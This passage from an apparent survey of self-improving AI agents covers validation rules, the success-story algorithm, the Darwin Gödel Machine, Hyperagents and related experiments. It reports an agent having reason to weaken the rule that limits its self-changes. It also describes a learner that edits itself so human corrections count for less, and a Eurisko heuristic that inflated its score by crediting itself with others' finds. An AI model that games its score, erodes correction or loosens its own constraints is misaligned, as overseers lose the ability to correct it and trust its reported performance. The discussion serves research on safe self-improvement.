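Suppose e is 2 percentage points and τ is 1. The robot then needs a measured improvement of 5 points, such as a fall in error from 20 per cent to 15. The old predictor's true error is at least 18 per cent and the new one's is at most 17, so true error falls by at least 1 point. With high probability, this holds for all the changes the robot approves. The robot can keep reusing the same validation data, provided nobody chooses the set or the thresholds by looking at those data.

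Under this rule, local improvements add up, so ten approved changes lower the true error by at least 10 points. If the true error starts at 20 per cent and the best predictor in the permitted set has an error of 10 per cent, the robot can make at most ten changes before it has to stop. However, the rule also makes the robot reject many smaller improvements. A change that lowered the true error by 3 points would pass only if the measurements happened to overstate the improvement. To halve e, the robot needs about four times as much validation data.

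The proofs assume that every example comes independently from the same unchanging source, that errors have a maximum size, and that the validation data are separate from the training data. The depot doesn't fit these assumptions well, because traffic changes with the seasons and the robot sees only the streets on its own routes. The theory also doesn't account for running time, only the number of examples. A planner that finds the same routes a hundred times faster leaves the set of predictors unchanged, so the theory allows it but doesn't count the time saved as an improvement.

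The most important assumption here is that the agent changes along one axis at a time. Suppose a designer limits the robot's polynomials to degree 3 and thinks this is safe. The robot then changes its architecture so that it divides the day into ten periods and fits a separate polynomial to each. It can now match any answers for forty different times, four in each period, although no polynomial has gone above degree 3. If the robot may keep dividing the day, there is no limit to the number of times whose answers it can match. Wang and colleagues accept that harmless-looking changes can combine like this. They say a realistic agent needs one limit for all its changes together, and that finding a practical way to calculate it is an open problem.

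The rule also has to stay in place. It blocks some changes that would raise the agent's score, so an agent that can edit the rule has a reason to weaken it. Wang and colleagues require either that the rule never change or that every change to it preserve the limit on capacity. They recognise that this leads to a regress, because whatever protects the rule must itself be protected, and they don't claim to have fully solved it.

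A validation test may also miss damage to the agent's ability to learn later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that an agent can look as competent as ever while corrections have less and less effect on it. In one of their examples, a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections edits itself so that the corrections gradually count for less. A delivery robot that did this might go on delivering parcels well, and its manager would notice the change only when the robot had to learn to keep off a school playing field.

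### Judging changes by what follows them

To measure how a change affects later learning, an agent has to wait and see. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, give a simple way to do this within a single life. Their *success-story algorithm* uses a clock, a running total of reward, and a stack, which is a list that the agent adds to and removes from only at the top. It works like this:

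1. Before the agent changes part of itself, it saves the old version on the stack.
2. Now and then it stops for a check. It works out its average reward per hour since the latest check that is still marked on the stack, and compares this with the average since the marked check before that one, or since the start of its life if there isn't one.
3. If the more recent average isn't higher, the agent undoes every change it has made since the latest marked check, removes that mark and compares again.
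4. When the more recent average is higher, or no marks are left, it marks the present time and carries on.

After each check, the average reward since every surviving mark is higher than the average since the mark before it. These averages include the time the agent spends searching for improvements and testing them, which much of the work on delegation leaves out.

Suppose the robot earns 1 point an hour for 100 hours, marks the time and adopts a new sorting routine. It earns 150 points in the next 100 hours, passes a check and adopts a new planner. It earns only 120 points over the next 100 hours, so at hour 300 it restores the old planner. It then writes a map reader, which takes so much time that it earns only 100 points between hours 300 and 400. At hour 400 it uses the map reader to build another new planner, and with that planner it earns 250 points in the next 100 hours.

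| Check | Points an hour since the start | Since the new sorting routine | Since the latest changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 200 | 1.25 | 1.50 | (none yet) | The sorting routine stays |
| Hour 300 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 1.20, first new planner | The old planner returns |
| Hour 500 | 1.44 | 1.55 | 1.75, map reader and second new planner | Everything stays |

The robot keeps the map reader, which earned nothing by itself, because it judges the map reader together with the planner that the map reader made possible. The sorting routine's average also includes everything the robot earned afterwards. Counting later rewards this way is a rough answer to the credit assignment problem, which arose when an auction gave no share of the later rewards to the decision to search for a planner.

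The timing of the checks can determine which modifications the robot keeps. If it had checked at hour 400, it would have found that it had averaged 1 point an hour since it began the map reader, against 1.23 since it adopted the sorting routine. It would have deleted the map reader just before the map reader became useful. Schmidhuber and colleagues say there is no good way to fix the timing in advance when nobody knows how long rewards will take to arrive. But the decision to run a check can be part of the policy that the agent modifies, so in principle an agent can learn when to check.

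### An experiment in a maze

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated agent in a maze of 23 by 23 squares with seven goals. The agent could sense only whether the way ahead, to the left or to the right was clear. It searched for short programs that would take it to each goal, giving more time to those with higher probability. Each time it succeeded, it raised the probability of the instructions it had just used. It had to find the four easiest goals in the first ten rounds, and one more goal in each later set of ten.

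Without any learning, the search took 27.8 million steps to find all seven goals once. An agent that kept every change to its probabilities took 1.82 million steps to complete all forty rounds, while one that used the success-story algorithm took 873,000. At the end, the first agent had 996 changes in force and the second had 63.

In one case, a local improvement made the next goal harder to reach. The shortest program for the fifth goal ended in an instruction to walk to a wall and turn right. After finding this program, the agent favoured that instruction so strongly that it was slow to try the jump instruction that the sixth goal required. When too much time had passed without a new reward, the algorithm undid the harmful changes. In the round when the sixth goal first appeared, the agent that could undo changes found all six goals in 85,000 steps, while the agent that kept every change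 needed 192,000.

Even so, the surviving changes weren't ideal for later goals. Schmidhuber and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent forgot its probabilities each time they added a goal. With the success-story algorithm, this agent needed more steps in total (1.05 million) than the agent that kept them, but fewer in the last round for each set of goals (6,230 over the four rounds instead of 9,920). Learning from earlier goals helped the agent find an acceptable route to a new one quickly, but made it less likely to find the best route.

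The experiment suited the algorithm. The goals came in order of difficulty, the maze never changed, and Schmidhuber and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each method. They acknowledge that learning can carry over only between tasks of a "particularly friendly kind". In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber later described earlier ways of adapting this kind of search as heuristic and "prone to overfitting". But the algorithm did make the agent much less sensitive to the learning rate. With it, the agent solved every task at every rate tested, whereas the agent that kept all its changes succeeded only at low rates when it carried its learning from one set of goals to the next.

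### What the algorithm cannot detect

The success-story algorithm compares the robot's present with its past, and other things may have changed in the meantime. If deliveries pay twice as well in December, almost any change the robot makes in November will survive the next check. The robot can't rerun December with its old planner to find out what it would have earned. A test on reserved tasks avoids this problem. The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* wrote many changes to itself and kept only one, after a further run on 256 tasks it had reserved for confirmation. But such a test only measures how the agent does on those tasks, so it would have missed the later benefit of the map reader.

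A good change can also hide a bad one. If the robot adopts a worse sorting routine and a much better planner between the same two checks, its average rises and both changes stay. The same can happen across several checks, because an early change gets credit for everything that follows. Conversely, the robot may discard a sound planner along with a bad sorting routine it adopted in the same period.

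Schmidhuber and colleagues don't claim that the surviving changes lead to the best policy, or that rewards will keep rising from one period to the next. They also can't say how fast an agent will improve, because this depends on its surroundings and the methods it starts with. Schmidhuber similarly notes in *Goedel Machines* that the algorithm measures usefulness by experience and doesn't necessarily favour changes that are provably best, though a robot that can't prove much about its streets may have only experience to go on.

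Some changes do irreversible harm before experience shows that they are bad. The algorithm would keep the planner that fails on day 67 through the first 66 days, and might then take several more days to remove it because the earlier good days would keep the average high. The robot could recover from that, but not from a planner that saves two minutes each morning by crossing a railway line, because the first bad result would destroy the robot before it could restore the old planner.

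## What self-improving programs have shown

Unlike a robot with one body, a program can survive a disastrous change to itself if someone runs the changed copy in an isolated environment and keeps the original. Many recent self-improving programs work this way. They give some evidence on whether an agent can foresee the gain from improving a method, where its meta-levels stop, and whether local improvements add up to an overall improvement.

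### Eurisko and its user

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes two programs by Douglas Lenat in its history of the field. The first, the Automated Mathematician, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to propose and evaluate mathematical concepts. The second, Eurisko, stored its heuristics as data that it could change and test. A heuristic for finding variants of a concept could also look for variants of another heuristic, so Eurisko needed no separate program for the meta-level. This was much like the single procedure the commenter had in mind.

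Eurisko scored each heuristic by how useful it had been. Lenat described one heuristic that reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. He eventually stopped the heuristics from modifying a small part of the code. Ren and colleagues repeat Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that Eurisko depended on its user to interpret its results and remove unproductive heuristics. Lenat therefore did much of the work of telling good changes from bad.

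In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022), Louis Kirsch and Schmidhuber tried to remove a different outside evaluator, the meta-optimiser, which is a second program that researchers often use to adjust how a neural network learns. Their networks change themselves, and variants that have scored better get more computing time, so a variant that is good at improving itself gets more chances to do so. This worked on simple tasks, such as choosing between slot machines. But the method still needs a rule for measuring the scores and sharing out the time, and the networks don't change that rule.

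### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Most recent systems are built around a language model. Ren and colleagues distinguish the model from its *scaffold*, which consists of the instructions, memory, tools and control code around it. They note that changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors described here change only the scaffold. They are examples of piecemeal modification because the model, which does most of the reasoning, stays the same.

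The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests. It starts with one coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, and puts it in an archive. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. A fixed routine shows a language model the parent's code and a record of one of its attempts at a task. The routine asks for one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer.
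3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the copy on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it works.

The survey *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) gives the main results for such systems. In 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, which uses problems from real software projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The score on Polyglot, which uses exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. A greedy version of the search, which pursues the best immediate score, reached only 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench.

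The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps weaker agents in an archive and can return to them later. Some of the most important improvements came through agents with lower scores. The robot's map reader was similar, but a badly timed check could have removed it.

Testing so many agents takes a lot of computation. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated the Polyglot experiment with the same models and number of rounds, using a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. They estimate that testing one agent on all 60 training tasks takes 0.89 million tokens. Testing 80 agents in full would take about 71 million, not counting the tokens used to write them. The actual total for testing is lower, because the system tests an agent on the remaining tasks only if it solves more than 40 per cent of the first ten.

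The machine can get better at improving itself because rewriting a coding agent is a coding task. An agent that gets better at the coding exercises should also get better at making the next requested change to its own code. A parcel-sorting robot, by contrast, would not get better at rewriting its sorting routine by getting better at sorting parcels. However good the machine's agents become, the routine that decides which changes to request stays the same.

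### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), which Schmidhuber helped to develop, uses a different rule for choosing which agents to build on. Its designers found that an agent's current score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. A high-scoring agent may rely on a trick that leaves little room for improvement, while a lower-scoring one may have code that is much easier to improve.

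They therefore judge an agent by its *clade*, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks, and each of its four offspring solves 20. Agent B solves 24, and each of its four offspring solves 33. A has the higher individual score, but its clade has solved 110 tasks out of 300 (37 per cent), while B's has solved 156 (52 per cent).

For each clade, the machine draws a random success rate from those that are plausible given the clade's record, then expands the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so the machine can choose it even when another clade has a better record.

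Zhou reports that the machine's estimates correlated at 0.778 with the measured success of whole clades, compared with 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's estimates. It was also 2.4 to 6.9 times faster. Its final agents were only slightly better. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, its best agent scored 56.7 per cent and the Darwin Gödel Machine's best scored 53.3 per cent, a difference of two tasks.

The machine's designers also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could simulate the original Gödel machine. The real system can only estimate this value from descendants it has already built and tested. The estimate helps it decide which line of search to continue, but is much less informative about an agent that has no descendants yet.

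### A meta agent that can edit itself

In *Hyperagents*, which first appeared in March 2026, Zhang and colleagues try to remove the fixed routine from the Darwin Gödel Machine. They put two agents in one Python program, which they call a *hyperagent*. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent can change any part of the program, including its own code. They reject adding another level to improve the routine because that would lead to a regress of meta-levels.

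The first version is deliberately simple. Its task agent passes each task to a language model once and returns the reply. Its meta agent receives the locations of the code and the earlier test results, the number of rounds remaining, and a single instruction to modify any part of the code.

The system keeps an archive and chooses parents at random, with a probability proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − m))) × 1 / (1 + number of working offspring)

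where m is the average of the three best scores so far. Suppose m is 0.6. An agent that scores 0.6 and has three working offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.125. One that scores 0.5 and has none gets 0.27, so the system is about twice as likely to choose the weaker agent.

Zhang and colleagues used four kinds of task:

- *Coding.* The agent solves Polyglot exercises.
- *Paper review.* It reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it.
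- *Robot rewards.* It writes the formula that rewards a simulated four-legged robot as the robot learns to move. The training task is to walk forward, and the test is to raise the robot's body as high as possible.
- *Mathematics grading.* It marks solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Zhang and colleagues kept this task for a later experiment.

On the full coding benchmark, the hyperagents' score rose from 0.084 to 0.267 in 80 rounds. This gain was similar to that of the original Darwin Gödel Machine, which went from 0.142 to 0.307, although nobody had designed the hyperagents specifically for coding.

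For paper review and robot rewards, the system worked on both tasks together for 100 rounds. Zhang and colleagues compared it with several alternatives. These are the median scores from five runs, on test tasks that the agents hadn't seen:

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Same, but the first meta agent makes every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Same, but each version replaces the last and there is no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
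| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing solution made by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review make the differences look larger than they are. The first task agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required form, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early gain came from fixing this. Without an archive, some runs did much better than the median, and the confidence interval goes up to 0.560.

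In the robot test, a formula that rewards only height teaches the robot to stand as tall as it can. The robot could get higher by jumping, but it would first have to crouch, which lowers its body. The hyperagents nearly always wrote formulas that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often wrote ones that left it standing.

Hyperagents did significantly better than the versions with a fixed meta agent or no archive, but not significantly better than the hand-adapted machine. This supports a limited version of the commenter's view. A meta agent that could change itself did about as well as one that people had adapted to the task, without requiring that work.

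### What carried over to a new task

A high score on paper review could mean that the system had become better at improving agents or that it had only found a better reviewer. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents from the first experiment to mathematics grading. They measured how much the score rose when the meta agent could write up to 50 new task agents but could no longer change itself.

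First they had to choose which hyperagents to move. They wanted ones whose descendants had improved quickly, so they averaged each descendant's gain over the chosen agent, giving later generations less weight. A gain of 0.10 counted as 0.06 for a child and 0.036 for a grandchild. This simple answer to the credit assignment problem rests on the guess that an agent deserves less credit for the gains of more distant descendants.

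They then separated the two agents by undoing all the changes in the files for one of them. Each of the five runs used a hyperagent from a different earlier run:

| What they moved | Gain in each run | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
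| Both agents | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same kind of test.

The meta agents wrote tools for their own work. One tool recorded the score of every version and compared recent averages with earlier ones. Another stored notes on what had gone wrong. In one run, the notes recorded that version 55 had reviewed papers with 63 per cent accuracy but was too harsh, and that version 64 was better balanced. Version 66 then accepted 94 per cent of papers, and accuracy fell to 52 per cent. In response, the meta agent wrote clearer grounds for rejection.

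These tools resemble the program in the second parable that logs past searches and picks the next method to improve. In this case, the effort put into the meta-level was worthwhile, even on a task the meta-level was not designed for.

The earlier improvements mainly gave hyperagents a head start. When Zhang and colleagues let the meta agent change itself again and ran the system for 200 rounds, hyperagents that began with those improvements reached 0.640 and those that began from nothing reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't significant. Both groups had started with a score of zero. Those that began from nothing scored zero because they didn't give their answers in the required form.

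When the system started with an existing, working grader that had no such fault to fix, it raised the grader's accuracy from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full set of problems.

### Another level, with a fixed top

Zhou describes a system from August 2026 that stacks the levels instead of merging them. The same language model plays text-based games using a *harness* (another word for a scaffold), rewrites the harness, and rewrites the strategy for rewriting the harness. The code that runs this last task never changes.

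Zhou compared the full system with a version whose rewriting strategy was fixed. The scores are percentages of progress through each game:

| Game | First harness | Fixed strategy | Editable strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 42.0 | 77.3 | 81.3 |
| Crafter | 11.6 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| TextWorld | 40.0 | 46.0 | 65.0 |
| MiniHack | 0.8 | 5.8 | 15.8 |
| NetHack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Rewriting the harness raised the average by 14.2 points, and rewriting the strategy as well added another 8.3. Allowing edits to the strategy made the largest difference in TextWorld, but according to the paper's list of settings, this feature was off for that game. That result is hard to weigh without a correction.

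The editable strategy made little difference on unseen tasks from another game. The system scored 1.00, 0.96 and 0.34 on three groups of tasks with a fixed strategy, and 0.98, 1.00 and 0.36 with an editable one.

This doesn't contradict the transfer test for hyperagents, because the two systems had very different starting points and run lengths. Zhang and colleagues gave their first meta agent a single line of instructions and let the system run for 100 rounds. Zhou's system already had procedures for choosing a starting version, recording lessons and selecting changes, and it ran for only five rounds. An improver probably gains more from improving itself when it starts out weak and runs for many rounds.

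Zhou also found that the largest gain usually came in the first round. In Crafter, the best version appeared in the fourth round, and the changes in the fifth made it worse. In NetHack, the model made too little progress for the system to identify which changes helped.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), which Zhou cites, poses a more serious challenge to this kind of work. It reports that automatic rewriting may do no better than giving the unchanged agent more computing power for each task. It also reports severe overfitting, in which changes help on the tasks used to select them but not on others. The robot in the first parable faces the same choice, because it can spend an hour looking for a better planner or give the old planner another hour. A higher score after self-modification doesn't show that the search was the better use of the time.

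### Combining changes and improving single parts

An archive keeps good changes but doesn't necessarily combine them. If one branch of the Darwin Gödel Machine finds a better editing tool and another finds a better way to check code, no agent gets both unless one branch independently makes the other's improvement. Group-Evolving Agents, a system from 2026, lets two parents share records of their work before they produce new versions. According to Zhou, the best agent from Group-Evolving Agents had eight of the nine key improvements the researchers identified, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's best had five. It solved 71 per cent of a set of SWE-bench problems, compared with 56.7 per cent for the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent.

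Changes that help on one kind of task can do harm on another. Zhou describes SICA, a self-improving coding agent that went from 17 to 53 per cent on 50 SWE-bench problems in 15 rounds. But it stayed at about 76 per cent on difficult mathematics and science questions, while the language model alone scored 87 per cent. The scaffold may have interrupted reasoning that the model could do better by itself.

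AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, avoids much of this difficulty by working on parts that are easy to test separately. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the system builds on the best ones. Google reports that one program used to train its Gemini models ran 23 per cent faster after AlphaEvolve changed it, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it improved a small part of the process that produces them.

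By Amdahl's law, these figures imply that the program took up only about 5 per cent of the training time. The overall gain is small but fairly secure, because the faster program does the same calculation and the rest of the training can continue unchanged. Google also reports that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for scheduling work in its data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. Google measured these gains itself, on systems that outsiders can't inspect.

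### What the programs leave fixed

All these programs leave some parts of the process outside their control:

| Program | What it can change | What stays fixed | Effort spent on improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's own code | The model, the tests, the choice of parents and the routine that writes requests | 80 rounds, with up to about 71 million tokens for testing on Polyglot |
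| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The coding agent's own code | The model, the tests and the rule for choosing a clade | 2.4 to 6.9 times faster than the Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | The model, the tests, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents | About 84 million tokens for 100 rounds on paper review and robot rewards |
| Zhou's system | The harness and the strategy for rewriting it | The model, the tests and the code that runs the top level | Five rounds, with up to 80 steps each on the harness and 50 on the strategy |
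| AlphaEvolve | The program a user gives it | The test that the user supplies | Depends on the problem |

Zhang and colleagues say that every real system has some fixed boundary, and that their system only moves it outwards. Their boundary separates what the agent can edit from what it can't, which isn't quite the same as nostalgebraist's boundary between what has been tested against alternatives and what hasn't. A meta agent may never test a procedure that it is free to edit, and researchers may have carefully tested one that the agent can't edit.

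In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the hyperagents change how the system chooses parents. Starting from random choice, the hyperagents wrote versions of a well-known rule that favours high scores but gives a bonus to options the system has seldom tried. The median score across paper review and robot rewards was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the hyperagents' rules and 0.532 with the researchers' formula. None of these differences was significant, so the experiment shows that a program can change this part of its search, but not that it does so better than people.

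They are equally cautious about the main results. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks and tests never changed. They say they haven't shown improvement that speeds itself up or continues without limit. They also compared systems by number of rounds, although some agents can use more computing per round than others.

The hyperagents used about 33 million of their 84 million tokens to write changes and the rest to test agents, and none to do work that anyone needed at the time. The researchers fixed the search at 100 rounds in advance, so the system never had to choose between searching and doing such work. We can therefore learn more from these experiments about how to search for improvements than about whether an agent can know when a search is worthwhile.

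### Whether the gains can sustain themselves

When AI systems improve the tools and methods used to build their successors, the gains can feed into further improvements. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this feedback would keep progress accelerating without more researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort produces roughly the same percentage increase in efficiency. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 raises the index by about 6.5 points. For the process to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. They roughly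 estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. They stress that the data and the model are very uncertain, and they think the figure has been rising. Even if it passed 15 per cent, the acceleration might be temporary, because if AI improved some algorithms much faster than others, the slow ones would eventually limit the process.
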